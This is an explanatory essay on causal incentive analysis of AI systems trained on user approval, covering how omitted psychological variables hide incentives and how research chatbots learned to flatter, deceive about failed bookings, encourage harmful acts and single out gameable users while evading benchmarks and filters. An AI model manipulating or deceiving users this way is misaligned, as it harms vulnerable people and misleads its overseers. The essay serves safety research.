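# When an AI system's learned model of people contains variables its designers left out

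## What are the two human models, and how can they differ?

Developers train many AI systems on signals that come from people, such as ratings, clicks and choices between two answers. Such a system can raise its reward by serving people better, and sometimes also by influencing them. Researchers in AI safety study this problem through incentive analysis. They ask which features of the world the training objective rewards a system for reacting to, and which it rewards the system for changing. To do this analysis, the designer needs a representation of the person giving the signals. The *designer's human model* is the set of variables and causal arrows the designer picks for that representation. The system also acquires a representation of people through training, called the *learned human model*, which nobody has to specify. If the learned model contains something that the designer's model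 leaves out, the designer's analysis covers a simpler version of the person than the one the system responds to.

Take a chatbot that its developer trains on thumbs-up ratings. The chatbot receives a message and produces a reply, the reply affects the user's opinion, and the opinion settles whether the user clicks thumbs-up. The designer draws a chain:

reply → user's opinion → rating

Suppose the trained chatbot has come to represent two more things about the user that do not appear in the drawing. One is *susceptibility*, meaning how readily a person gives approval or changes their beliefs in response to influence that does not serve them. The other is *mood*, a passing emotional state.

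The example is simplified, but developers do train models on users' approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the GPT-4o model behind ChatGPT that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to several other reward signals. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model produces responses to a prompt, the developer's reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that several changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post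 establishes that the model represented anyone's mood or susceptibility.

### The designer's drawing

The standard tool is the *causal influence diagram*. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a graph with three types of node, connected by one-way arrows that never form a loop. A decision node stands for the agent's choice. A utility node stands for what training maximises, and no arrow leaves it. All other variables are structure nodes. An arrow from one variable to another normally means that changing the first can change the second. An arrow into a decision node also means that the agent observes the first variable before it chooses. In the chatbot's diagram, the reply is the decision, the rating is the utility, the opinion is a structure node, and an arrow runs from the user's message to the reply.

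A variable can matter to a decision even if no arrow runs directly from it to the decision. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to maximise the user's fitness. The best recommendation depends on the user's physical activity, which the system cannot measure. But activity causes steps, so the system can use the step count from a fitness tracker as a proxy. Similarly, the chatbot cannot measure a user's susceptibility directly, but people leave traces of it in what they write.

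Designers draw these diagrams because they can infer incentives from the arrows before they know any of the quantities involved. Different training set-ups also give different diagrams, so a designer can compare them and reject the set-ups with bad incentives. But as Everitt and colleagues state in their 2021 paper, the designer must already know the causal relationships, and the graph doesn't show how strong one incentive is relative to another.

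The content-recommendation diagram by Everitt and colleagues is the closest published example to the chatbot. An algorithm chooses posts (the decision). The posts affect the user's opinion, and posts and opinion together affect clicks (the utility). Because a path runs from the posts through the opinion to the clicks, the algorithm may gain clicks by shifting the opinion. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so a recommender might do better by showing posts that stir strong emotions. Their diagram has no node for emotion, and they use it only to explain what might happen inside the "opinion" node.

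### Missing variables, merged variables, missing arrows

A designer's human model can lack a variable that the learned one contains. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) begin with what they call a naive diagram of a news recommender, which contains the record of a user's recent clicks, the next recommendation and the reward. They then imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, so a designer who relied on the naive diagram would expect both to respond the same way to an article on federal politics, though Alice is more likely to read it. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a variable for the interests that a user's clicks do not capture, with an arrow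 from it to the next state of the record. They also add an arrow from each recommendation to the user's later interests, because what people read can change what interests them. The enlarged diagram has a path from the recommendation through the user's interests to the reward, which the naive diagram lacked.

Susceptibility is missing from the chatbot's diagram in this way. Two users can ask the same question and hold the same views but differ in how much flattery will influence them.

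The designer can also merge several variables into one, which is harder to notice. For example, a single node called "user's opinion" might cover what the user thinks of the subject, what they think of the chatbot and how they feel. This is usually called *coarse-graining*. *Discovering Agents* (2022), a paper on how to identify agents by causal experiments, treats a choice of variables as a frame for the system. It shows that whether a node is classified as a decision, a utility or neither can depend on which other nodes the modeller has included.

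Merging variables is not always harmful. *Discovering Agents* describes a learning system with an actor that selects actions and a critic that predicts their rewards. A coarse diagram with only some of the variables correctly shows that the system has an incentive to influence its surroundings and its reward. A more detailed diagram that fails to treat the actor as an agent gives the wrong result, so adding nodes does not by itself make a diagram safer. In the chatbot's case, a designer who merges mood with opinion can still see that the system may benefit from influencing the merged node. But the designer cannot see what kind of influence is involved, because a reply that informs the user and a reply that frightens them both act through that node. *Discovering Agents* recommends that it be fully clear how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it, and neither is fully clear for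 a node that mixes belief with feeling.

Finally, a model may include all the variables but omit an arrow between them. According to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), the recommender's incentive to control user opinion depends on two arrows, one from the content to the opinion and one from the opinion to the clicks. If either arrow is missing, the incentive disappears from the analysis, whether or not the influence exists in reality. The paper proposes removing the second arrow deliberately. The designer would reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's *original* opinions, so changing the user's mind would not increase the reward.

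Whether the arrow is really gone depends on how the designer builds the click predictor. *Discovering Agents* points out that developers commonly train such predictors on past user data, which reflect how people react to what a recommender shows them. If people reacted differently, the predictor would be different, and so would the recommender trained against it. The system's behaviour then depends on how people respond to influence, but the original drawing has no arrow for this. The proposal was probably meant to use another procedure, as *Discovering Agents* grants, but the same drawing fits both. The chatbot's designer could make a more obvious version of the mistake by including mood as a cause of ratings, because irritable people rate harshly, but drawing no arrow from the reply to the mood.

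### A trait and a state

Susceptibility and mood are both missing from the chatbot's diagram, but they create different incentives. Susceptibility is a trait that stays fixed within a single conversation, so the chatbot's reply can depend on it but cannot change it. Mood is a state that a reply can change.

Suppose, for illustration, that one user in four is susceptible to flattery. An honest reply gets a thumbs-up from 70 per cent of users in both groups, while a flattering reply gets one from 90 per cent of susceptible users and 40 per cent of the rest. A chatbot that cannot tell the groups apart does best by being honest with everyone, because flattering everyone would get a thumbs-up only 52.5 per cent of the time. A chatbot that can tell them apart can reach 75 per cent by flattering the susceptible users and being honest with the rest. The whole gain comes from letting the reply depend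 on the trait, without making anyone more susceptible. The literature calls this a *response incentive*.

Suppose the variable is mood, and that calm users approve of an honest reply 70 per cent of the time, while worried users approve of a reassuring reply 90 per cent of the time. If the chatbot could only detect worry, it would gain the extra approval only from users who arrived worried. But it can also worry a calm user with an alarming remark early in the conversation, then reassure them in the next reply. If the remark itself loses little approval, the chatbot gets higher ratings by causing the worry. It therefore has an *instrumental control incentive*, an incentive to influence a variable as a means of gaining utility.

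The distinction depends on what the decision can affect. In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues note that a recommender could benefit from controlling a user's original opinions but cannot, because those opinions precede its choice. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues gives the example of gravity, which we may wish were weaker but can do little about.

Treating susceptibility as fixed is a modelling choice, and a questionable one over longer periods. Months of flattery might well make a person easier or harder to flatter, and the diagram would then need an arrow from the replies to the trait. Similarly, the interests that Kasirzadeh and Evans add to their diagram look fixed when the recommender picks one article, but they can drift over many recommendations.

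### The learned human model

A designer's human model is a diagram that anyone can inspect. The learned model is usually implicit in the network's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, so it can represent a user's mood without any line of code labelled "mood". Kasirzadeh and Evans observe that recommenders normally use the record of a user's past behaviour instead of estimating the user's hidden interests.

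Language models also learn about people from human writing. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, explain why learning to predict text would lead a model to represent feelings. A frustrated customer words a message differently from a satisfied one, so a model that represents the frustration predicts the wording better. They presume that models also learn to represent hunger, fatigue and disorientation, which few designers would think to put in a diagram. Such knowledge may also help models deal with people. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Representations in Large Language Models* reports that models which predicted a counterpart's emotions more accurately got better results in synthetic negotiations, though a generally stronger model might be better at both.

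Researchers look for these representations in a model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers a network computes while processing text. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but the activations change with every word. A *probe* is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains to predict an attribute from the activations. *Steering* means changing the activations along a chosen direction and checking whether the output changes. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the attribute, and steering tests whether the model's output depends on that information.

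Sofroniew and colleagues used all of these on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They derived a direction in the activations for each of 171 emotion words. Readings at the end of a user's message correlated only weakly (0.11) with those just before the model's reply, so the model seems to represent the user's feelings separately from the tone of its own answer. The model appears to retrieve an emotion from earlier parts of the conversation when it becomes relevant, and the directions do not continuously track any one person's state. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found that the emotion in a user's prompt remained detectable for hundreds of generated words or word fragments, in tests on English, Reddit-style text. The two results are compatible because a probe can recover information that the model does not hold in a dedicated running record. A single node called "mood" would therefore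 simplify what the network contains.

The evidence for susceptibility is more indirect. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) trains probes to detect whether persuasion succeeds in a conversation and whether a speaker scores high or low on the "Big Five" personality traits. Both are related to susceptibility but don't measure it, and the probed model was not the one that generated the conversations.

A representation also doesn't have to be true of the person. In one test by Sofroniew and colleagues, a user writes that they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, activity along the "terrified" direction rose, though the user's words were just as cheerful. The researchers interpret this activity as the model's assessment of the situation, not of how the user feels. An analyst who read it as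 the user's mood would misunderstand both the user and the model.

The *user model* is the part of the learned human model that concerns the person in the current conversation. It is what the system believes about that person, where "believes" means only that the network carries the information and its output can depend on it. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues lists among the limits of its method that incentives often depend as much on an agent's beliefs as on the facts. For example, a chatbot that mistakes a stubborn user for a susceptible one will flatter that user, fail to persuade them, and get a lower rating. A designer who had measured the user's real susceptibility perfectly would still not have predicted the flattery.

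## What does an incentive analysis miss when a psychological variable is left out?

*Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, gives exact definitions of response incentives and instrumental control incentives, and these definitions show what goes wrong when a diagram lacks a variable. To make calculations possible in a causal influence diagram, the paper gives every variable except the decision a function. The function computes the variable's value from its *parents* (the variables with arrows into it) and one random input of its own. In the chatbot's diagram, the function for the rating takes the user's opinion and a random input that covers whatever else might affect the rating. The decision has no function until a *policy* supplies one by specifying which reply the chatbot gives to each thing it might observe. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

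The random inputs stand for factors that the designer has not modelled. The framework assumes that these inputs are independent of one another, so an unmodelled factor may directly affect any one variable but not two. If tiredness makes people both type curtly and rate harshly, the random inputs for the message and the rating would be correlated, so the designer has to give tiredness its own node.

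### Definitions and tests

In a diagram with one decision, each kind of incentive has a definition based on the agent's optimal behaviour and a test that uses only the diagram's arrows.

A variable has *value of information* if seeing it before deciding lets an agent reach a higher expected utility. *Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) gives the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. The weather forecast helps him because the grass depends on the weather, but knowing whether his newspaper came this morning does not.

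The test adds an arrow from the variable to the decision, if there isn't one already, and treats the decision and everything else the agent observes as known. The variable passes if information can still travel from it to a utility that the decision affects. The rule for whether it can is called *d-separation*. Information can travel along arrows in either direction, but a known variable stops it in the middle of a chain (A → B → C) or at a common cause (A ← B → C). At a common effect (A → B ← C), information gets through only if B, or something that B affects, is known. An observation that passes the test is *requisite*. An optimal policy can ignore a nonrequisite one, as Mr Jones can ignore his newspaper.

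There is a response incentive on a variable if, for every optimal policy, there are some circumstances in which setting the variable to a different value would change the decision while the policy stayed the same. On the graph, the analyst deletes the arrows into the decision from nonrequisite observations, then looks for a directed path from the variable to the decision. The agent can respond to the variable without observing it directly if it observes one of the variable's effects.

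The definition of an instrumental control incentive relies on a *nested counterfactual*, a "what if" inside another "what if". *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who can put a lecture online, which affects test results both by changing attendance and in other ways. Suppose the lecturer teaches in person. The nested counterfactual is the test result that would follow if as many students turned up as would have for an online lecture, with everything else about the in-person lecture unchanged. It isolates the part of the decision's effect that passes through attendance. *Incentives from a causal perspective* describes this as giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only through the chosen variable and one that acts in all other ways. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on that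 variable if, under every optimal policy, replacing the first copy with some alternative changes the expected utility. The graphical test is whether the variable lies on a directed path from the decision to the utility.

Passing one of these tests means that at least one choice of functions and probabilities for the graph would produce the incentive, and failing means that none would.

### A diagram can only prove absence

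Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. They point out that a designer can use a diagram to show that such a goal is absent, but never that it is present. If there is no directed path from one variable to another, the second cannot depend on the first. An arrow means only that the second may depend on the first, because the function behind the arrow can ignore its input.

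The assurance an incentive analysis provides therefore depends entirely on the arrows the designer did not draw. An unnecessary arrow may lead the designer to worry about an incentive that doesn't exist, but if a real arrow is missing, the proof of safety rests on a false premise. A designer who leaves out a variable also leaves out all its arrows, probably without having considered each one.

The requirement that the designer already know the causal relationships is therefore hard to meet. As *Discovering Agents* remarks, modellers often just assume a causal model without much justification. Carey (2024), one of the framework's developers, suggests in the doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that the need for this knowledge is one reason only a handful of later works have used the concepts in practical experiments. Psychology makes the requirement even harder to meet,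 since nobody has a complete list of the things in a user's mind that affect a rating.

### Case A: a trait that leaves traces

This example and its numbers are fictional. A chatbot comments on people's business plans, and 2 per cent of its users are susceptible to flattery. Users who are not susceptible approve of an honest reply with probability 0.8 and a flattering reply with probability 0.4. Susceptible users approve of an honest reply with probability 0.3 and a flattering reply with probability 0.9.

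The chatbot cannot observe susceptibility, but users mention personal details, such as their job, their family or a recent disappointment, and a certain pattern in these details is a cue. The cue appears in 90 per cent of susceptible users and 1 per cent of the others. Out of 10,000 users, 200 are susceptible and 180 of them show the cue, as do 98 of the other 9,800. The probability that a user who shows the cue is susceptible is therefore 180/278, or about 0.65.

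If p is the probability that a user is susceptible, flattery has an expected reward of 0.4 + 0.5p and honesty has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.5p, so flattery does better when p exceeds 0.4. The best available policy is therefore to flatter the users who show the cue and be honest with everyone else.

| Policy | Approval, not susceptible | Approval, susceptible | Approval, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
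| Honest to all | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.790 |
| Flattery to all | 0.400 | 0.900 | 0.410 |
| Flattery to those who show the cue | 0.796 | 0.840 | 0.797 |
| Flattery to exactly the susceptible | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.802 |

A chatbot that uses the cue to target flattery gets seven more thumbs-up per thousand conversations than an honest one. A designer comparing the two in a randomised trial would need more than 50,000 rated conversations on each side to detect that difference reliably, and would then see it as a slight improvement. The change is large for susceptible users, because nine in ten of them now get flattery instead of an honest opinion of their plan.

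Now take the designer's diagram, without susceptibility. (The node for the user's opinion makes no difference here, so it can go.)

question → reply → rating

question → rating

details → reply

The designer has drawn no arrow from the details to the rating, reasonably assuming that someone's family has no bearing on whether a comment about their business plan is any good. That leaves two routes by which the details could carry information about the rating. The first runs through the reply, which blocks it because the reply is known and sits in the middle of a chain. The second runs from the details to the reply, back up to the question and on to the rating. On this route the reply is a common effect, so knowing it lets information through, but the question is a common cause and is also known, so it blocks the route. The details are therefore nonrequisite. Given the drawing, the designer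 can correctly conclude that some optimal policy ignores them and that there is no response incentive on anything upstream of them.

Adding susceptibility means adding two arrows:

susceptibility → details

susceptibility → rating

Adding susceptibility to the graph as a common cause of the details and the rating opens a path between them. The chatbot does not observe susceptibility, so the path is not blocked. The details therefore become requisite, their arrow into the reply survives the pruning, and a directed path now leads from susceptibility through the details to the reply. This means the graph admits a response incentive on susceptibility. The incentive does exist in the numerical example, because the best policy is unique and, if someone made an unsusceptible user susceptible, the cue would usually appear and the reply would switch from honesty to flattery.

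There is still no instrumental control incentive on susceptibility, because no arrow leads to it from the reply.

If the cue were weaker, the same enlarged graph would indicate an incentive that did not exist. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent instead of 1, only 180 of the 670 users with the cue would be susceptible, or about 0.27. That is below the break-even point, so honesty to everyone would be optimal and the response incentive would vanish without any change to the arrows. For flattery to be optimal, the cue has to be at least about 33 times as common among susceptible users as among the rest, a threshold the graph does not show. Two independent cues that are each six times as common would suffice together, so a system could acquire the incentive just by getting better at combining what people tell it.

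Fairness research has a closely related problem. Carey, Langlois and colleagues apply response incentives to *counterfactual fairness*, the requirement that a decision should not react causally to a protected attribute such as race or gender. Susceptibility is not usually a protected attribute, but the chatbot in case A fails the requirement in the same way as a hiring system that infers gender from a university degree. Everitt and colleagues write in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that exactly when a system has an incentive to use an observation as a proxy for something else is an open question, though they think value of information and response incentives give clues.

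In a longer conversation, the same omission also hides the chatbot's incentive to seek personal details. The reward-tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues discusses variables that affect reward only through the agent's own later actions. An agent's only instrumental reason to influence such a variable is to make it more informative about something else. The personal details in case A are such a variable. If the chatbot can ask a question before it comments on the plan, it cannot make the user more susceptible, but it can get the user to talk about themselves. The answer can raise expected approval by up to 0.007, so the chatbot gains from asking as long as the question itself lowers approval by less than the answer raises it. In the designer's diagram, the details have no effect on expected approval, so the chatbot's questions would look merely friendly.

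### Case B: a mood that the reply creates

In another fictional example, a chatbot answers questions about minor symptoms and ends every reply with the same sound advice. It can open plainly or with an alarming sentence about what the symptom might mean. The user is distressed with probability 0.2 after a plain opening and 0.7 after an alarming one. Distressed users are grateful for the advice and approve with probability 0.9, while calm users approve with probability 0.7. The opening affects the rating only through the user's distress.

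The plain opening earns 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.74. The alarming one earns 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84.

The true diagram is reply → mood → rating, so mood lies on a directed path from the decision to the utility. The nested counterfactual measures how much of the gain depends on mood. If users saw the alarming opening but had the mood they would have had after the plain one, expected approval would fall from 0.84 to 0.74, the same as with the plain opening. The whole gain of ten percentage points therefore comes from upsetting users, and without that effect alarming them would not be the optimal policy.

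Without the mood node, the diagram is reply → rating. It contains no error. It can include the correct approval rates for both openings, and it will correctly predict the average rating under any policy. But because it has no node for mood, it can neither show nor rule out an incentive for the chatbot to distress people. A designer who checks the diagram for control incentives will find only the trivial one on the rating itself.

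That designer has good reason to be pleased with the alarming opening, since users rate it ten points higher. But a different opening could explain the symptom clearly and raise the share of users who understand it from 0.2 to 0.7. If users who understand approve with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.7, this opening would produce the same diagram and the same ratings, so the designer could not tell from the data represented whether an opening frightened users or helped them.

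The reward-tampering paper cites a hypothesis of this form about real systems, that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to generate more "likes". Everitt and colleagues do not claim that it is true. If it is, a diagram with only posts and likes would correctly represent the effect as an arrow from posts to likes.

Putting mood back into the diagram helps only if its arrows are right, and it may not be possible to tell from records of past conversations which arrows are right. A small example in the appendix to Carey's thesis also applies to the chatbot. Suppose an alarming opening always distresses the user and a plain one never does. In one world, the rating gains one point for the alarming wording and one for the distress. In another, it gains two points for the wording, and distress has no effect. The chatbot has an instrumental control incentive on distress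 only in the first world, yet any given policy produces the same openings, moods and ratings in both. To tell the worlds apart, someone would have to intervene on mood directly, for instance by calming a user who had read the alarming opening and checking whether the rating dropped.

Even a careful experiment might not measure the size of the incentive. The nested counterfactual combines the reply a user received with the mood the same user would have had after a different reply, and nobody can observe both. Carey calls these "cross-world" queries and notes that they are sometimes impossible to answer, even in principle, without further independence assumptions. The calculation in case B was easy because the example included those assumptions. If an anxious temperament made some users both easier to frighten and more generous with their ratings, comparing distressed users with calm ones would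 no longer isolate the effect of distress.

### Which omissions make a diagram false?

The smaller diagram only omits mood in case B, but it gets the details wrong in case A. The independence assumption explains why. In case B, mood depends on the reply and a random input, and the rating depends on mood and another random input. Substituting the first function into the second makes the rating depend on the reply and the two random inputs. Since nothing else in the smaller diagram depends on those inputs, they can be treated as one, and the single arrow from reply to rating is an exact summary.

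The substitution fails in case A. Susceptibility influences both the details and the rating, so without its own node it becomes part of the random inputs to both. Those inputs are then no longer independent, and no choice of functions can make the designer's diagram fit. The designer could match the statistics by drawing an arrow from the details to the rating, and the diagram would then at least show that the chatbot may react to the details. But it would also represent mentioning a recent disappointment as a *cause* of approving of flattery, which is untrue, and it would still omit the trait that the chatbot exploits.

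Omitting a variable generally makes a diagram false if that variable directly affects two or more of the remaining variables. If it directly affects only one, the diagram can still be true, provided the designer draws arrows to that one from whatever influences the missing variable. The simple chain in which a reply changes the user's opinion and the opinion determines the rating can fail this condition, because it has no direct arrow from reply to rating. If mood is not part of opinion, the chain implies that a reply can raise the rating only by changing what the user thinks. Case B shows how this can be false.

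Mood can be both a mediator and a common cause. The distress that a reply causes lies between the reply and the rating, so the diagram can account for its effect without a separate variable. The mood in which a user *arrives* affects both the wording of their first message and their rating, so it is a common cause, like susceptibility. A designer who leaves out mood altogether therefore omits both a mediator and a common cause.

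The missing variable is easier to discover in case A, where the designer's diagram is false, than in case B. The diagram in case A implies that personal details and ratings are unrelated once the question and the reply are fixed. Under an honest chatbot, users who show the cue would approve with probability 0.48 and the others with probability 0.80, so a designer who happened to split the ratings by that cue would see that something was missing. But it is hard to know which detail to pick, since the cue appears in fewer than 3 per cent of conversations. In case B, the smaller diagram implies nothing that the data could contradict, so a designer will find the missing node only by asking how the alarming opening leads users to approve.

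An omitted variable may also affect nothing else in the diagram. Suppose that a certain style of reply leaves users lonelier but has no effect on their ratings. A diagram without loneliness is accurate, and the chatbot has no instrumental control incentive on loneliness because it gains nothing by making anyone lonely, but users could still end up lonelier. A commenter on the forum post *Counterfactual control incentives* argued that the content recommender has the same problem. Even after a redesign has removed the incentive to control users' opinions, the arrow from posts to opinions remains, and opinions may shift as a side effect. Carey defines a separate concept, the *impact incentive*, that covers an agent's influence on a variable whether or not the influence serves its utility. An analyst can apply it only to variables in the diagram.

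### Case C: informing and agitating in one node

The recommender diagram in *Agent Incentives* does have a psychological node, "opinion". Imagine two posts about a proposed local tax, one that explains it and one that enrages the reader. Let the opinion node take two values, engaged and indifferent. Without either post, 30 per cent of users are engaged, and each post raises this to 60 per cent. Engaged users click on the next item with probability 0.5 and indifferent ones with probability 0.2, so either post lifts the click rate from 0.29 to 0.38. (These numbers are fictional too.)

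Here the diagram is accurate and shows a control incentive on opinion, but it doesn't distinguish the explanation from the provocation. With these numbers, the incentive is also equally strong for both posts. A designer who objects to any influence on opinion will therefore forbid both, while one who thinks a news service should be allowed to inform people will allow both.

Merging the two states can also hide the incentive to choose provocation over explanation. If engaged users click with probability 0.6 when they are angry and 0.4 when they are merely well informed, the enraging post earns a click rate of 0.44 and the explanatory one 0.32. The merged node cannot account for this difference because, as before, 60 per cent of users are engaged after either post. The recommender diagram represents the difference through its direct arrow from posts to clicks. The nested counterfactual keeps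 the enraging post but gives users the "opinion" that the explanatory post would have left them with, and the click rate stays at 0.44. On this calculation, none of the enraging post's advantage comes from its effect on the user's mind. All of it is assigned to the direct arrow, which a designer would expect to represent only the appeal of the post itself.

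## Do trained systems pick out and exploit susceptible users?

A chatbot that maximised approval would flatter the susceptible users in case A and alarm the calm ones in case B. But training only approximates that policy, and developers usually start from a model that has already had safety training. Such a model might never produce the exploitative replies during training, in which case the incentive would do no harm.

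The first evidence that training finds them came from recommender systems. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite a 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues and the one by Kasirzadeh and Evans as empirical demonstrations that maximising user feedback can create incentives to influence people in problematic ways. They test this in language models, and also test whether training will single out the users on whom such influence works.

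### Training on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose safety training kept its replies almost entirely unproblematic. Chatbot developers normally get a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply, without a second reply to compare it to, so the researchers used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual replies labelled good or bad.

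In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, and another language model took the user's point of view and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the model on the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as positive examples and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as negative ones. They repeated the process with each new version until the ratings stopped rising. They built four environments and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write about 128,000 different openings for them.

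| Environment | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user wants to give in to a problem such as drinking, gambling or violence | Encourage the user |
| Booking-assistance | A booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | Claim success, cast doubt on the plan or ignore the failure |
| Action-advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the bad consequences |
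| Political-questions | A question reveals the user's political views | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

At first, Williams and colleagues made every simulated user *gameable*, meaning that the model could get positive feedback from the user by harmful means. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training went on. This surprised the researchers, because KTO finds new behaviour only through random variation in the model's replies, and the replies that got the most approval often went directly against the model's safety training. The same happened with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

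The environments reward different kinds of influence. In action-advice, later ratings improve if the user goes on to take the harmful action. The user's choice therefore lies on a path from the reply to the reward, and the chatbot has an instrumental control incentive on it. In booking-assistance, the chatbot has a similar incentive on the user's belief about whether the booking went through. In political-questions, the user's opinion comes before the reply, so the chatbot only has to adapt to it.

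### A 2 per cent minority

For therapy-talk, Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that every user would reward encouragement, since many people who seek help value a difficult truth. They split the users into gameable and non-gameable groups and gave the rating model different instructions for each. The chatbot also saw different background notes for each group, similar to the memory that some chatbots keep about a person. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot therapist, and that the others were independent and made their own decisions.

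Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible to manipulation, the trained chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in that group and responded appropriately to the vast majority of the others. The effect showed little sign of fading at even smaller fractions.

Targeting gameable users raised average approval in case A by less than one percentage point. The model probably still learned to do it, even when few users were gameable, because KTO trains on individual conversations at the two extremes of approval rather than comparing averages. A reply that a gameable user rates very highly can become a positive example even if such users are rare. As long as something in the conversation distinguishes them, the model can learn one reply for them and keep another for everyone else.

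Williams and colleagues also checked that the user's description was what changed the model's behaviour. When a user with no background notes asked about trying an illegal drug, a model trained with 10 per cent gameable users advised against it. When the researchers added two lines describing the user as over-dependent, the model recommended the drug. They compare this to a *backdoor*, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but this behaviour came from ordinary training on feedback.

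The researchers then had this model write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, even when it had been told in the background notes that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user. Occasionally it wrote that it would exploit the user's vulnerability. These texts are weak evidence of what causes the behaviour, because the researchers repeatedly pressed the model in the prompt to state its deepest motives. Earlier research had also found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer.

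### Which cues are enough?

A note that a user is gullible makes that user very easy to identify, so Williams and colleagues tried four other ways to distinguish gameable users from other users, with equal numbers of each.

In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had when the notes described gameable users as gullible. The researchers suggest that a safety-trained model may take extra care with a user it has been told is gullible, and so try fewer harmful replies.

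Two other versions had no notes. When the user's message made their type fairly clear, the chatbot again learned faster. When the message made the type hard to tell, the chatbot struggled to separate the groups in one exchange but had no trouble when it had two exchanges.

In the last version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could learn a user's type only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others. Williams and colleagues expect these rates to depend on how common gameable users are, because a chatbot that is unsure about a user faces the same trade-off as in case A.

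None of these versions combined a subtle cue with a small minority. The 2 per cent result comes from users whose type was almost explicit in their notes.

The colour experiment also complicates the search for a susceptibility variable inside a model. A chatbot can encourage people who like red without representing susceptibility, because it only needs to have learned which replies earn their approval.

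### Benchmarks, safety data and filters

Standard tests largely failed to detect the problem. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on one benchmark for toxic language and two for sycophancy, which measure how far a model's answers shift towards what the user appears to want. Scores often stayed the same as the original model's even when every user in training was gameable. When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, there were no differences.

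The harmful behaviour carried over easily to kinds of problem that the researchers had held back from training, and sometimes to a different environment, so the models had not simply memorised a few bad replies. It is more likely that the benchmarks failed to detect the behaviour because they contain nothing resembling the descriptions that triggered it.

The researchers tested two countermeasures. The first, mixing standard safety data into every training round, did little to reduce the behaviour in therapy-talk, even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the training material. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the model had become safer, even though it still encouraged gameable users.

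The second countermeasure was to filter the conversations before training, discarding those that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful. The researchers tried a general instruction, a set of written principles and a five-point scale of harm. Another version used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best.

The filter failed for two reasons. In booking-assistance, it stopped the chatbot from lying about completed bookings, but the chatbot switched to subtler steering that the filter frequently missed. The filter had access to the failed booking, and its instructions explicitly described hiding errors as deception. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter did detect the harm, and the conversations it let through were much less problematic than the chatbot's average output. The chatbot still learned to be harmful from the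 borderline cases that remained.

A language model used as a judge can still detect the more overt behaviour after training if the developer runs it on conversations like those the chatbot was trained on. Outside evaluators don't normally have these conversations, so their tests may never include whatever triggers the behaviour.

### What the simulations leave open

Williams and colleagues set out to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, but they don't estimate how common it is. All the feedback came from simulated users. The booking tool always failed, and in action-advice a harmful choice led to a good experience and higher ratings, a set-up they call unrealistic. In the mixed therapy experiments, they wrote both the weakness and the cue that signals it into the simulated users. They argue that the results matter as long as a small fraction of real users give feedback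 like the simulated users', which seems likely, but they don't show that those real users would be as easy to recognise.

The experiments show that the reply depends on the cue. Because nobody looked inside the trained models, the experiments don't show whether the models formed a general variable for susceptibility or learned a collection of phrases that predict approval.

As evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human annotators' approval learned to mislead the annotators about factual and coding questions. But a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it. It can learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but it can't target one annotator's weaknesses the way it can target those of a user who has just described their life.

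*Lowering the Bar* makes this comparison within a single training set-up.

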